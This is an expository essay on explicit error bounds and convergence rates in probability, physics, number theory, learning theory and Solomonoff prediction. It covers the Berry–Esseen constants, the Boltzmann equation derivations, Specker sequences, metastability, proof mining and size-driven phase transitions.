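Add up n independent draws from one distribution, subtract the expected total, and divide by the total's standard deviation. According to the central limit theorem, the distribution of the result approaches the bell-shaped normal curve as n grows. The Berry–Esseen theorem, which dates from the early 1940s, caps the error at every finite n:

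largest error ≤ C · β₃/√n.

The error at a threshold x is the gap between the true probability of a result at or below x and the probability under the normal curve. The cap holds for every x. β₃ is the average cubed distance of a draw from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is 1 for a fair coin and larger for distributions with rare, extreme values.

*Two friendly proofs of the Berry-Esseen theorem* (Vershynin, 2026) explains where the √n comes from. One proof compares the Fourier transforms of the two distributions, because the transform of a sum of independent draws is the product of their transforms. For a single draw, the transform matches the normal one in the terms that depend on the mean and variance. The first mismatch is of order β₃/n^(3/2), and over n draws these mismatches add up to about β₃/√n. The match holds only at low frequencies, so the proof also smooths out the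 jumps in the distribution, which adds an error of the same order.

Shevtsova (2013), in *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen inequality*, proved that C = 0.4690 is large enough for every distribution with a finite β₃. Esseen showed in 1956 that no constant below 0.4097 is large enough. For events that either happen or don't, 0.4097 is sufficient, according to *The Berry–Esseen constant*. The table applies both constants to counts of such events.

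| Probability of the event | Trials n | Cap with C = 0.4690 | Cap with C = 0.4097 | True largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (fair coin) | 100 | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 (fair coin) | 10,000 | 0.0047 | 0.0041 | 0.0040 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

For the coin, the cap is close to the actual error. The chance of at most 50 heads in 100 tosses is 0.5398, and the normal curve gives 0.5, an error of 0.0398. Nearly all of this error arises because the number of heads is always a whole number, while the normal curve is continuous. Evaluating the curve at 50.5 instead of 50 also gives 0.5398.

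An event with probability 0.001 happens about once in 1,000 trials. β₃ is then about 31.6, almost the same as √n, so the cap on the error is 0.41 even with the smaller constant. That barely constrains a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. The normal curve is also a poor approximation here, since it gives a 16% chance that the event happens a negative number of times.

Reducing the cap to 0.01 takes about 1,700 tosses of the coin but 1.7 million trials of the rare event. Although C is the same for every distribution, no single n is large enough for every event, because β₃ grows without limit as the probability goes to zero. If the probability is always 1/n, the largest error stays near 0.24 however large n becomes.

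The cap also applies to the absolute error, so it is little help with very small probabilities. Under the normal curve, the chance of more than 5,250 heads in 10,000 tosses is about 3 in 10 million, but the cap on the error is 0.0041, about 14,000 times larger. Showing that a disaster is very unlikely requires a theorem that bounds the tail of the distribution directly.

How small the error bound must be depends on its use. In *Explicit non-asymptotic bounds for the distance to the first-order Edgeworth expansion*, Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2021) consider a test that should wrongly reject a true hypothesis with a set probability, such as 5%. If the bound exceeds 5%, it cannot rule out that the test almost never rejects. They allow any distribution whose kurtosis, a measure of tail heaviness, is at most 9. The bound is then too large up to 593 observations for a 10% test, 2,375 for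 a 5% test and 59,389 for a 1% test. Their remedy is to add a correction for skewness to the normal curve. Under some smoothness conditions, the remaining error shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, and they give all the constants.

### Realistic sizes and realistic times

Butterfield's principle, as later writers state it, requires only that a weaker form of the limiting behaviour appear somewhere before the limit. In *Had We But World Enough, and Time... But We Don't!* (2018), the philosopher of physics Patricia Palacios argues that the behaviour must also appear at the sizes and times of real systems. Butterfield had asked for realistic numbers of particles, but others left out this condition when they turned his argument into a principle.

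Palacios finds that the infinite-size limit passes this test for phase transitions. An ordinary sample has around 10²³ particles, and at that size no experiment could distinguish the steep curve in Butterfield's magnet example from its limit.

The infinite-time limit is harder to justify. Physicists predict the measured properties of a gas by averaging over all its possible microscopic states. One explanation of why this works relies on a theorem about averages over time. If the gas is ergodic, which roughly means that it eventually visits every region of its possible states, the average of a property over infinite time equals its average over states. But a measurement may take a fraction of a second, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

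Tatiana and Paul Ehrenfest's dog-flea model shows how much this can matter. Two dogs share 100 fleas. Every second, one flea, chosen at random, jumps to the other dog. In the long run each dog has 50 fleas on average, and usually between 40 and 60.

Suppose all the fleas start on one dog. When that dog has k fleas more than its equal share of 50, the next flea to jump is more likely to come from it, and the expected excess falls by 2%. After t jumps the expected excess is 50 × 0.98^t. The dog's expected average is about 72 fleas over the first 100 jumps, far from the long-run value of 50, and 50.25 over the first 10,000.

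Palacios cites simulations by Gérard Emch and Chuang Liu that agree with this. In a run of 100 jumps the numbers kept drifting, while a run of 10,000 matched the equilibrium distribution well. Both runs are long compared with a single jump, but a measurement must also be long compared with the time it takes for the effect of the starting state to fade, which here grows with the number of fleas. With 10,000 fleas and still only one jump per second, 10,000 jumps would again be too few, and the first dog would have about 72% of the fleas on average over the run.

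Emch and Liu call an approximation controllable if we can estimate numerically how far it departs from the real system. Palacios proposes that infinite limits should meet this standard, with estimates that cover realistic values. The long-run average of the dog-flea model is controllable, since the 2% rule gives the expected error after any number of jumps. For a real gas, nobody has a comparable formula for every quantity of interest. In the worst case, an average could take as long to settle as the gas takes to pass through all its states, which is far longer than the age of the universe.

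Palacios disputes the claim that the infinite-time theorem explains equilibrium. She does not doubt equilibrium itself, since real gases do settle quickly. Her formal criterion requires the behaviour to appear both at some finite value and at realistic values, but the first condition is redundant because the second implies it. The criterion applies to each use of a limit separately. For example, some physicists use the infinite-size limit to show that a gas almost never deviates from its average properties. Palacios points out that at 10²³ particles, the theorem behind this makes such deviations improbable, but not improbable enough to rule them out in nature.

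### How long the Boltzmann equation holds

The Boltzmann equation of 1872 describes a dilute gas by a single density over positions and velocities, which changes as the particles move and collide. It assumes that two particles about to collide are statistically independent. Deriving it from Newton's laws requires a limit in which the number of particles N goes to infinity and their diameter ε goes to zero. In three dimensions, Nε² stays fixed, so each particle keeps colliding at about the same rate while the fraction of space they fill goes to zero.

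In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that the density of a gas of hard spheres converges to the solution of the Boltzmann equation in this limit. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues explain in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (2026) that his proof works only for a small fraction of the mean free time, the average time between a particle's collisions. In ordinary air this time is well under a billionth of a second. Lanford wrote the density as a sum over possible collision histories, and the sum converges only for short times. After about one mean free time, the groups of particles linked by collisions are expected to become enormous.

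Nearly fifty years later, Deng, Hani and Ma (2024) removed this restriction in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*. They divide the period into short steps. At each step they separate the part of the distribution in which particles are independent from the part that records correlations. The independent part follows the Boltzmann equation closely, so they expand only the correlations, which they trace back through all earlier steps. The number of possible collision histories is still huge, but each time particles that share a history meet again, their positions and velocities must be precisely matched, which makes the event less likely by some power of ε. Deng, Hani and Ma prove that these factors outweigh the number of histories, so the derivation holds for as long as the Boltzmann equation has a suitably regular solution.

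Deng and colleagues prove that the error is at most ε^θ, where θ is a positive number that depends only on the dimension. But this bound holds only once ε is "small enough", and they don't say how small that is. The period the theorem covers can also grow as ε shrinks, but only about as fast as log|log ε|, which they don't expect to be the best possible.

The slow growth matters in *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025), where the same three mathematicians go on from the gas to the equations of fluid flow. A gas behaves like a fluid when its particles collide very often, so they let the collision rate α go to infinity as well. They require the product of α, the time and a bound on the size of the solution, each counted as at least 1, to be far smaller than √(log|log ε|), up to an unspecified constant.

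For an atom in a box one metre wide, ε is roughly 10⁻¹⁰, and the square root is about 1.8. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ it is only 2.3. For the square root to reach 10, ε would have to be smaller than 1 divided by a number with more than 10⁴³ digits. For air in such a box, α is in the millions. The theorem shows that the fluid equations follow in the limit, but it gives no usable error bound for any real gas. This limitation of the proof is no evidence that the Boltzmann equation fails, and engineers have good experimental reasons to trust the equation.

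Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, raises a different objection. The share of space that the particles fill goes to zero in the derivation, so the resulting equations describe a thin gas whose particles collide often, not a dense fluid such as water. He is right about the scope, and Deng and colleagues state in their 2024 abstract that the result concerns a rarefied gas. Gao also correctly points out that particles in a dense fluid are not independent before they collide, but this is not a flaw in a theorem about gases that stay dilute.

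### Counting primes

The prime number theorem has an error bound that is both explicit and small. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x. The theorem implies that the ratio of π(x) to li(x), the integral of 1/log t from 0 to x, goes to 1. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upward

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · log x/(8π),

where the π on the right is the ordinary 3.14159….

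At x = 10¹⁰ there are 455,052,511 primes. The formula li(x) is off by about 3,100, and the cap on its error is about 91,600, or 0.02% of the total. Nobody needs the cap at that size, because computers have counted the primes. But at x = 10¹⁰⁰, where counting is infeasible, the cap is about 9 × 10⁵⁰ on a total of 4 × 10⁹⁷, so li(x) is correct to about 46 digits. The cap limits the size of the error but not its sign, which eventually changes.

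Each nontrivial zero of Riemann's zeta function adds a wave to the error, with a height of roughly x raised to the real part of the zero. The Riemann hypothesis states that this real part is always 1/2, and Schoenfeld's bound depended on that assumption for half a century. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Schoenfeld's bound now holds without any unproved assumption.

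A weaker result would not have given as useful a bound. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) notes that on 6 October an OpenAI model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, under which the real parts of the zeros stay below some number smaller than 1. Suppose that number were 0.9 and the error at most x^0.9. At x = 10¹⁰ the bound would be a billion, more than twice the number of primes up to x, so it would not even rule out there being no primes. At x = 10¹⁰⁰ the same bound would give about seven correct digits.

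### Bounds that rule nothing out

A vacuous bound is true but rules nothing out, like a bound of 300% on an error rate. Machine learning researchers have proved many such bounds. A generalization bound uses a trained model's error rate on n training examples to limit its error rate on new data from the same source. One simple version also depends on the number of bits needed to describe the model.

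For a single model that one picks before seeing the data, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its training error rate by more than g is at most e^(−2ng²). To cover every model at once, one fixes a code in advance and allows a model with an L-bit description a failure probability of δ/2^L. If no codeword is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most δ. Solving for g shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

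true error ≤ training error + √((L · log 2 + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

A small network with 471,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has an L of about 15 million. With 55,000 training images, the bound allows the true error rate to exceed the training error rate by about 970 percentage points. For the bound to be 10 points with δ = 0.05, the description could be at most about 1,580 bits long.

More careful accounting of this kind is not enough to solve the problem. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Ordinary networks still learned to match every training image to its random label, though they could do no better than chance on new images. A bound that uses only the type of network and its training error therefore has to allow for a 90% error rate, even when the labels are real and the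 network does well. A tighter bound must use information about the particular network that training produced.

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed an error bound in 2017 for a network of 471,000 weights that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. They replaced each weight with a random one close to it. If the network still works with imprecise weights, fewer bits are enough to describe them. The bound was 16.1%, while the randomized network's measured error was 3.4%. When they trained on random labels, the bound rose above 100%, as it should.

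Testing the network directly gives a much tighter guarantee. If we test a single finished network on 10,000 images kept out of training, L is zero in the formula and the gap is 1.2 percentage points. The training-data bound is more interesting as an explanation because it ties the network's success to a short description of what it learned.

Language models have far more weights but also far more data. In 2023 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for them by training a model of GPT-2's size, about 124 million weights, to be highly compressible. They bounded its average loss on new documents at about 12.1 bits per token (a word or part of one), compared with 15.6 bits for guessing at random among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. They also bounded how often its first choice of next token is wrong at about 96%, which is informative only because random guessing is wrong more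 than 99.99% of the time.

In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues extended the approach to Llama 2, with up to 70 billion weights, by counting each token as a data point instead of each document, as the earlier bound had. This makes n much larger and the gap much smaller, but the new bound applies to fresh next tokens after passages in the training text rather than to new documents. Neither bound covers text from a different source, or prompts that an opponent has chosen to make the model fail.

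## When the proof gives no rate: extracting one or extrapolating

The ergodic theorem that Palacios criticises guarantees that averages converge but gives no rate. A convergence proof may give no rate either because nobody has worked out the one implicit in it or because there is no rate that a computer program could calculate.

### A sequence with no computable rate

Suppose all computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. Let rₙ be the sum of 2^(−i) over those of the first n programs that halt within n steps. If only programs 2 and 5 of the first 10 programs halt within 10 steps, then r₁₀ = 1/4 + 1/32 = 0.28125. Running the first n programs for n steps each is enough to compute rₙ. The sequence never decreases and never exceeds 1, so it converges to a limit r. Sequences of this type are called Specker sequences, after Ernst Specker, who published the first example in 1949.

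Suppose a program could compute, for any accuracy we choose, how far along the sequence we must go to be that close to r. To find out whether program 20 ever halts, we would compute a step N, at least 20, at which r_N is less than 2^(−20) from r. If program 20 is still running at step N, it will never halt, because halting later would add 2^(−20) to the sum. The same method would work for every program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. So no program can compute a rate for this sequence.

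For any single accuracy, a suitable N exists and some program prints it, but no one program can find N for every accuracy.

As Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner explain in *Local stability of ergodic averages* (2007), the obstacle to computing a rate is unpredictability, not slowness. If a sequence of fractions decreases to zero, however slowly, a program can wait until it drops below 0.01 and know that it will never rise again. In a Specker sequence, another jump may always be coming. Knowing the limit isn't always enough to compute a rate either. Avigad and colleagues describe a sequence that is 0 except for one spike of height 1/j for each program j that halts. Its limit is 0, but no program can compute, for every height, when the last spike of at least that height has passed.

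### Metastability

No fixed number of terms is enough to bring every nondecreasing sequence between 0 and 1 close to its limit, since such a sequence may stay at 0 for a trillion terms and then jump to 1. *Soft analysis, hard analysis, and the finite convergence principle* (Tao, 2007) shows what one can guarantee instead.

Terms 1 to 1,024 divide into ten stretches, from term 1 to term 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and so on up to 512 to 1,024. A sequence that rose by more than 0.1 over every stretch would rise by more than 1 in total, which no sequence in the class can do. So every sequence in the class, including Specker's, changes by at most 0.1 between term N and term 2N for some N no larger than 512.

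Tao calls this metastability, a name Jennifer Chayes suggested. In general, we pick a tolerance ε and a function F, and look for an N such that the sequence varies by at most ε between N and F(N). Longer stretches make the bound on N much larger. With F(N) = 2^N, the stretches begin at 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with 19,729 digits. For a tolerance of 0.1, N could be as large as a tower of nine 2s.

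A sequence converges exactly when it has such a stretch for every ε and every F, as Tao notes in *Norm convergence of multiple ergodic averages for commuting transformations* (2007). If the sequence did not converge, then for some ε it would change by more than ε after every N, and we could choose F so that every stretch included such a change. The new formulation is useful because one bound on N can cover a class of sequences that has no common rate.

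However, the stability may end at F(N). The sequence that jumps after a trillion terms is stable from term 1 to term 2, but we can't predict the jump from that. Metastability is useful to someone who needs a quantity to hold still for a period fixed in advance and can choose when that period starts, but it is little use to someone who needs the quantity to stay near its limit from then on.

### Proof mining

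In the 1950s the logician Georg Kreisel asked what more we learn from a proof than that the theorem is true. Since about 1990, Ulrich Kohlenbach has developed this idea into proof mining, a set of methods for extracting bounds from proofs that appear to contain none. According to *Logical Metatheorems for Abstract Spaces axiomatized in Positive Bounded Logic II* (Kohlenbach, Neri and Wei, 2026), he was computing metastable bounds before Tao gave them that name.

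The method replaces each statement in a proof with a version that has explicit bounds. Steps such as "this sequence is increasing and bounded, so it converges" are difficult because the proof then uses a point beyond which the sequence stays nearly constant, and no program can find that point in general. But the rest of the proof often needs the sequence to be nearly constant only over some finite stretch. The proof miner works out how long that stretch must be, uses its length to define F, and replaces the limit with a metastable stretch. The bound on N then gives a bound in the final theorem.

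Logicians have also proved general theorems that guarantee a computable bound for proofs of a suitable form and identify the data the bound depends on. Kohlenbach and colleagues extend these guarantees to some proofs that use ultraproducts, which are infinite structures built from a family of smaller ones. They apply this result to get explicit bounds for a theorem about subsets of groups. Conant's original proof of that theorem used an ultraproduct and gave no computable bound.

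Sometimes proof mining produces a full rate of convergence. Kohlenbach extracted a polynomial rate from Heinz Bauschke's proof about an algorithm that repeatedly projects a point onto several convex sets. Bauschke had shown that the distance the point moves in each round tends to zero. That distance never increases, so once it is small, it stays small. As *Quantitative results on a generalized viscosity approximation method* (2025) points out, one cannot in general compute a rate of convergence from a metastable bound without an extra fact like this.

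### Rates in the ergodic theorem

A clock hand of length 1 turns by the same angle at every tick, and we average the position of its tip over the first n ticks. As n grows, the average approaches the centre of the clock if the hand moves, and stays at distance 1 if it doesn't. If a full turn takes a million ticks, the average is still about 0.64 from the centre after 500,000 ticks and first reaches it after the full million. A slower hand takes longer, so no fixed number of ticks is enough to bring the average close to its limit for every angle.

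John von Neumann's mean ergodic theorem states that if a linear transformation of a Hilbert space never makes a vector longer, the averages of any vector's successive images under it converge. Avigad and colleagues cite a result by Ulrich Krengel showing that even a single system can lack a rate that holds for every region. For any ergodic system on the unit interval and any chosen rate, the fraction of time spent in some region converges more slowly than that rate.

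They also construct a system in which no program can compute the rate. They divide an interval into infinitely many pieces, one for each program, and treat each piece as a circle. If program i halts, piece i rotates by a small amount, which is smaller the later the program halts. If the program never halts, the piece doesn't rotate. A computer can calculate the rotation to any accuracy, because a program that has run for a long time without halting can cause only a tiny one. The rate in question is for the fraction of time that a point spends in the left half of its piece. This fraction goes to 1/2 for every point on a rotating piece and stays at 1 or 0 on a still one. A program that computed the rate could therefore determine which programs halt, which is impossible.

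A program can compute a rate if it is also given the norm, or overall size, of the limit. The norms of the averages never fall below that of the limit but get arbitrarily close to it, so the program can keep computing averages until one has a norm close enough. In an ergodic system the limit is the average over the whole space, which one can often calculate directly. Each such case then has a computable rate, though by Krengel's result no single rate holds for all of them.

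The metastable bound of Avigad and colleagues covers every case. It depends only on F and on the ratio of the norm of the averaged quantity to the tolerance. Avigad and Rute discuss a related result in *Oscillation and the mean ergodic theorem for uniformly convex Banach spaces* (2012) that gives a sense of the bound's size. If the quantity has norm 1, its averages can change by 0.1 or more at most 62,500 times. So at least one of the first 62,501 stretches (from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and so on) has no such change. That stretch starts no later than 2^62,500, a number with 18,815 digits.

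Avigad and Rute also give a lower bound, which limits how far the upper bound could be improved. Their example combines many clock hands, each turning at half the speed of the one before. With 25 hands, the averages change by at least 0.1 in each of the first 25 doublings, so no general bound for these stretches can be below 2^25, or about 34 million. The upper bound is vastly larger and useless for planning an experiment, but it does establish a maximum wait that does not depend on the system. However, limiting the number of changes does not determine when they happen, just as bounding the total error of Solomonoff's predictor does not determine when its errors occur.

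### Finite-size scaling

When nobody can prove a usable bound, researchers can instead measure a system at several sizes and extrapolate, as AI developers do with scaling laws for language models. Physicists use a well-developed version of this method, finite-size scaling, to infer the behaviour of a large magnet from simulations of small ones.

In a magnet near its critical temperature T_c, the spins line up in patches. The typical width of a patch, called the correlation length, grows in proportion to |T − T_c|^(−ν), where ν is a constant. A sample behaves almost like an infinite one as long as the patches are much narrower than it is. Its finite size starts to matter when the patches are about as wide as the sample. In a sample of width L, the apparent transition temperature therefore differs from T_c by an amount proportional to L^(−1/ν).

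For a square grid of spins that point up or down, ν is 1, so doubling the width halves the shift. Suppose the apparent transition in simulations is at 2.320 for L = 16 and at 2.295 for L = 32, in the usual units. The shift has fallen by 0.025, so another 0.025 should remain, and T_c should be about 2.270. Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 gives 2.269.

Physicists trust such an estimate more when a theory predicts the form of the correction, when curves from different sizes coincide after rescaling, and when leaving out the smallest sizes hardly changes the answer. All of this assumes the simulated samples are large enough to show the behaviour that matters. In *Spin models from nonlinear cellular automata* (2025), scaling from small systems seemed to indicate a gradual crossover, but larger simulations indicated an abrupt phase transition.

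### The primes and their estimate

In 1914 John Littlewood proved that the difference between π(x), the number of primes up to x, and the estimate li(x) changes sign infinitely often. Yet li(x) is slightly too high wherever anyone has checked. Gauss compared the two up to three million, and Jan Büthe showed in 2015 that π(x) stays below li(x) at least as far as 10¹⁹.

Littlewood's proof that π(x) − li(x) changes sign gave no upper bound for the first change. It treated the cases where the Riemann hypothesis is true and where it is false separately. Stanley Skewes extracted a bound of 10^(10^(10^34)) from the first case in 1933, and in 1955 he proved a bound of 10^(10^(10^964)) that did not depend on the hypothesis. Both figures are from *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)* (2025). Mathematicians have since found much smaller bounds. According to *A new bound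 for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)*, π(x) exceeds li(x) for at least 10¹⁵⁴ consecutive integers near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, though there may be an earlier crossing.

It would have been hard to predict from the data that π(x) eventually overtakes li(x). The difference between them is a steady shortfall in π(x) of about √x/log x, plus waves from the zeros of the zeta function, and π(x) gets ahead only when enough waves line up. Littlewood showed that, relative to √x/log x, the highest peaks grow at least in proportion to log log log x, which is 1.33 at 10¹⁹ and still only 1.89 at 10³¹⁶.

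*An asymptotic upper bound on prime gaps* (2015) extrapolates from x below 10¹⁰, where it finds that the average shortfall, suitably scaled, is roughly proportional to α − log log log x, with α about 1.3. This would put the crossing near 10¹⁷, where Büthe's result rules one out. A small error in the fit makes the prediction worthless, because the crossing moves to about 10¹⁸⁴ if α is 1.8 and to about 10³⁴⁸ if α is 1.9.

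The corresponding estimate for twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, fails much sooner. *An analog of the Skewes number for twin primes* (2007) reports that the count first exceeds the estimate at the pair 1,369,391 and 1,369,393.

The data were a poor guide only to the sign of the difference. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the size of the difference stays within Schoenfeld's bound both before and after the sign changes.

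### A lattice that changes its behaviour at a set size

In *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions* (2015), Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues construct theoretical materials for which extrapolation from small samples fails completely. Each material is a square lattice of spins with d possible states per spin. Up to a threshold width, the ground state (the lowest-energy state) is classical, meaning that each spin has its own definite value. Beyond the threshold, the ground state is that of the Toric Code, a quantum model in which spins across the whole lattice are entangled.

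| States per spin, d | Threshold width, in lattice sites |
|---|---|
| 6 | 15 |
| 7 | 84 |
| 8 | 420 |
| 9 | 33 million |
| 10 | 5.2 × 10^36,534 |

Two of each spin's d states belong to the Toric Code, and the others act as colours. The interactions between spins favour colourings that follow certain matching rules. As long as a colouring can follow all the rules, it has lower energy than the Toric Code. For d = 7, the rules force cycles of length 3, 4 and 7, so the pattern repeats every 84 sites. One local arrangement appears only once per repeat, and Bausch and colleagues add an energy penalty for it. A lattice wider than 84 sites cannot avoid the penalty, which raises the colouring's energy above the Toric Code's.

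For d = 9 and d = 10, the colours instead encode the steps of a Turing machine, a simple computer, that runs for a very long time, and the colouring fails when the machine halts. The longest-running machine with five internal states takes 47,176,870 steps, and dividing by √2 gives the 33 million in the table. The entry for d = 10 uses the six-state record of the time, which has since been broken, so the threshold is far larger than the table shows. A reader's comment on Aaronson's *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on* puts the record after 2022 at roughly a tower of fifteen 10s, and the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* lists a further improvement in June 2025.

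The energy gap between the ground state and the next state up stays constant right up to the threshold, so measurements below it show no trend for finite-size scaling to extrapolate. The interaction strengths don't indicate where the threshold is either.

Bausch and colleagues chose these contrived lattices because they could solve them exactly, and the results do not show that ordinary magnets behave this way. Still, some of the thresholds fall at realistic sizes. With spins 0.3 nanometres apart, 33 million of them span about a centimetre, so a sample a few millimetres wide would be classical and one a few centimetres wide would not. For d = 10, no sample could reach the threshold, so the infinite lattice is the wrong model for every real sample.

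Bausch and colleagues also prove that the threshold can grow faster than any computable function of d. This follows from the halting problem, as with Specker's sequence, because a program that could calculate a safe size for every lattice in the family could also determine which Turing machines halt.

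## The ideal predictor: a bounded total error without a timetable

No program can compute a convergence rate for Specker's sequence or for Solomonoff's predictor, even though the predictor's total error over all time has an explicit bound.

The predictor works on sequences of zeros and ones. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter describe a general-purpose computer running a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses. A given program of length ℓ has probability 2^(−ℓ). The weight of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the computer's output begins with x. It is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs that make the output begin with x and need every one of their bits to do so.

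To predict the next symbol after x, the predictor compares M(x0) with M(x1). Infinitely many programs fit the symbols so far, but suppose there were only two, a 10-bit program that continues with 0 and a 12-bit program that continues with 1. The 10-bit program has four times the weight of the other, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 0.8.

### Where the cap comes from

Suppose a program of k bits generates the whole sequence, and let pₜ be the probability that the predictor gives to the symbol that actually comes at step t. The total weight of all programs is at most 1 at the start. Each new symbol eliminates the programs that got it wrong and leaves at most a fraction pₜ of the weight. The true program is never eliminated, so the weight can't fall below 2^(−k). For every n, therefore,

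p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ ≥ 2^(−k).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: the total of −log pₜ over all steps is at most k log 2. The error at step t is 1 − pₜ, the probability that the predictor gave to the wrong symbol. Since 1 − p is never larger than −log p,

(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₃) + … ≤ k log 2 ≈ 0.693k.

For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, the predictor's total error over all time is at most about 693. It gives the true symbol a probability of 1/2 or less at most 1,000 times, because each such step uses up at least log 2 of the total. The error exceeds 1% on at most about 69,300 steps, and the average error over the first million steps is below 0.07%.

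These figures assume that the program is written for the same machine that defines the weights. Otherwise the program needs an interpreter in front of it. An interpreter of 5,000 bits would raise the cap from 693 to about 4,159. This increase is the machine-dependent constant that mathematicians usually add to the bound.

The cap allows 1,000 fifty-fifty predictions, whether they come in the first 1,000 steps or a billion steps apart. A short program can print a trillion zeros and then the binary digits of π. The predictor soon assigns a high probability to 0 and is nearly perfect for most of the first trillion steps, then makes a large error at the first 1. Nothing in the first trillion symbols distinguishes this sequence from one that is zero forever.

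The bound does guarantee something like the metastable stretches described earlier. Suppose we want 1,000 consecutive steps with no error above 1%. If we divide the sequence into blocks of 1,000 steps, at most about 69,300 blocks contain a larger error, so a block without one must occur within roughly the first 69 million steps. But we can't identify that block in advance, and the next one may contain a larger error.

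### No computable timetable

Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that bounds on the total error give no information about the nth prediction in particular, and they cite a result of Hutter's that gives the error at each step. For a computable sequence, the error at step n is 2^(−K(n)), up to constant factors that depend on the sequence but not on n. Here K(n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of n, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs n.

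The lower bound comes from programs that reproduce the sequence correctly up to step n − 1 and then print the wrong symbol. Such a program has to contain the true program and a description of n, so its length is about k + K(n). Because it fits everything seen before step n, its weight counts toward the error at step n.

The error therefore depends on how simple the position is to describe, as well as on how late it comes. In a sequence of zeros, the error at step 10¹⁰⁰ is around 2^(−30), or one in a billion, times a constant, because the number 10¹⁰⁰ has a short description, perhaps 30 bits on a convenient machine. A typical 100-digit number takes more than 300 bits to describe, and the error there is around 10⁻⁹⁰ or less. The predictor is therefore far less certain of another zero at step 10¹⁰⁰ than at most of the earlier steps with 100-digit numbers.

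It follows that no computable rate exists. Suppose f is a computable function that goes to zero, and f(n) is proposed as a cap on the error at step n. Let n_j be the first position at which f is below 2^(−j). A program can find n_j by computing f(1), f(2) and so on, so describing n_j takes little more than describing j, which needs about 2 log₂ j bits at most. The error at n_j is then at least a constant times 1/j², while the proposed cap is below 2^(−j). At j = 50, 1/j² is 0.0004 and 2^(−j) is about 10⁻¹⁵. Whatever the constant, the error at n_j exceeds the cap for all large enough j.

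This is what it means for the predictor's confidence to approach 1 more slowly than any computable function. It happens on every computable sequence, even one that is all zeros. But Rathmanner and Hutter note that the error at step t is below 1/t except at a vanishing fraction of steps, and they reasonably call this fast convergence for simple sequences. Someone who cares about average performance can rely on it, though it helps less when the prediction at one particular step has to be right.

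### Patterns inside an arbitrary sequence

The cap of 0.693k is useful when a short program generates the whole sequence, but often only part of a sequence is predictable. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but describing a thousand films might take 10¹³ bits, which caps the total error at about 7 trillion. The total error on a thousand labels can't exceed 1,000 anyway, so the bound is vacuous.

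A simpler case is a sequence such as 00 11 00 00 11 00, in which every second bit copies the one before and the others are arbitrary. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane concluded that the predictor's error on the copied bits goes to zero. But their proof relied on a private communication that Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find in print, and it gave no convergence rate.

The earlier derivation does not apply here because it needs a true program that keeps the total weight above 2^(−k). If the free bits are coin tosses, no short program generates them, and the total weight keeps shrinking as the predictor sees more bits. A program that breaks the pattern may then hold a noticeable share of the remaining weight.

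Bauwens and Kuznetsov study the predictor's error as a game between two players. The first places weight on continuations that break the pattern. The second spreads probability over the sequences that keep to the pattern, without knowing which one will occur, and tries to keep the first player's weight small relative to that probability. A winning strategy for the first player gives a lower bound on the predictor's error, and a winning strategy for the second gives an upper bound.

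They prove that for some computable patterns no constant caps the summed error on the pattern's bits. There are arbitrarily long strings on which the sum is at least proportional to log N/(log log N)², where N is the string's length. That expression grows very slowly, from 2.5 at N = 10¹² to 7.8 at N = 10¹⁰⁰.

The sum of the squared errors is bounded, but this doesn't guarantee that the sum of the errors is. For example, errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum, while their squares add up to about 1.64. A finite sum of squares still forces the errors to zero, so the predictor learns the pattern. It also limits how often the errors can be large. If the squares add up to S, the error exceeds 0.1 at fewer than 100·S steps.

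However, S may be enormous. For a pattern that a k-bit program can check, Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a cap of order k⁴ · 2^(2k), and they don't know whether a polynomial cap is possible. For classification by a k-bit rule that runs within a fixed time limit, they prove a much smaller cap of order k³(log k)⁴. With k = 100 and all unspecified constants set to 1, the first cap is about 10⁶⁸ and the second about 450 million. Neither is a usable number of examples, and the true constants could make both larger.

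The predictor's total error can be unbounded even when the rule labels everything 0, if the inputs are bad enough. This happens because the predictor has to model the inputs as well as the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out that the problem goes away in a variant that takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels.

### Computable substitutes

Since nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, its practical relevance depends on approximations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that approximating it undermines the standard reply to another objection.

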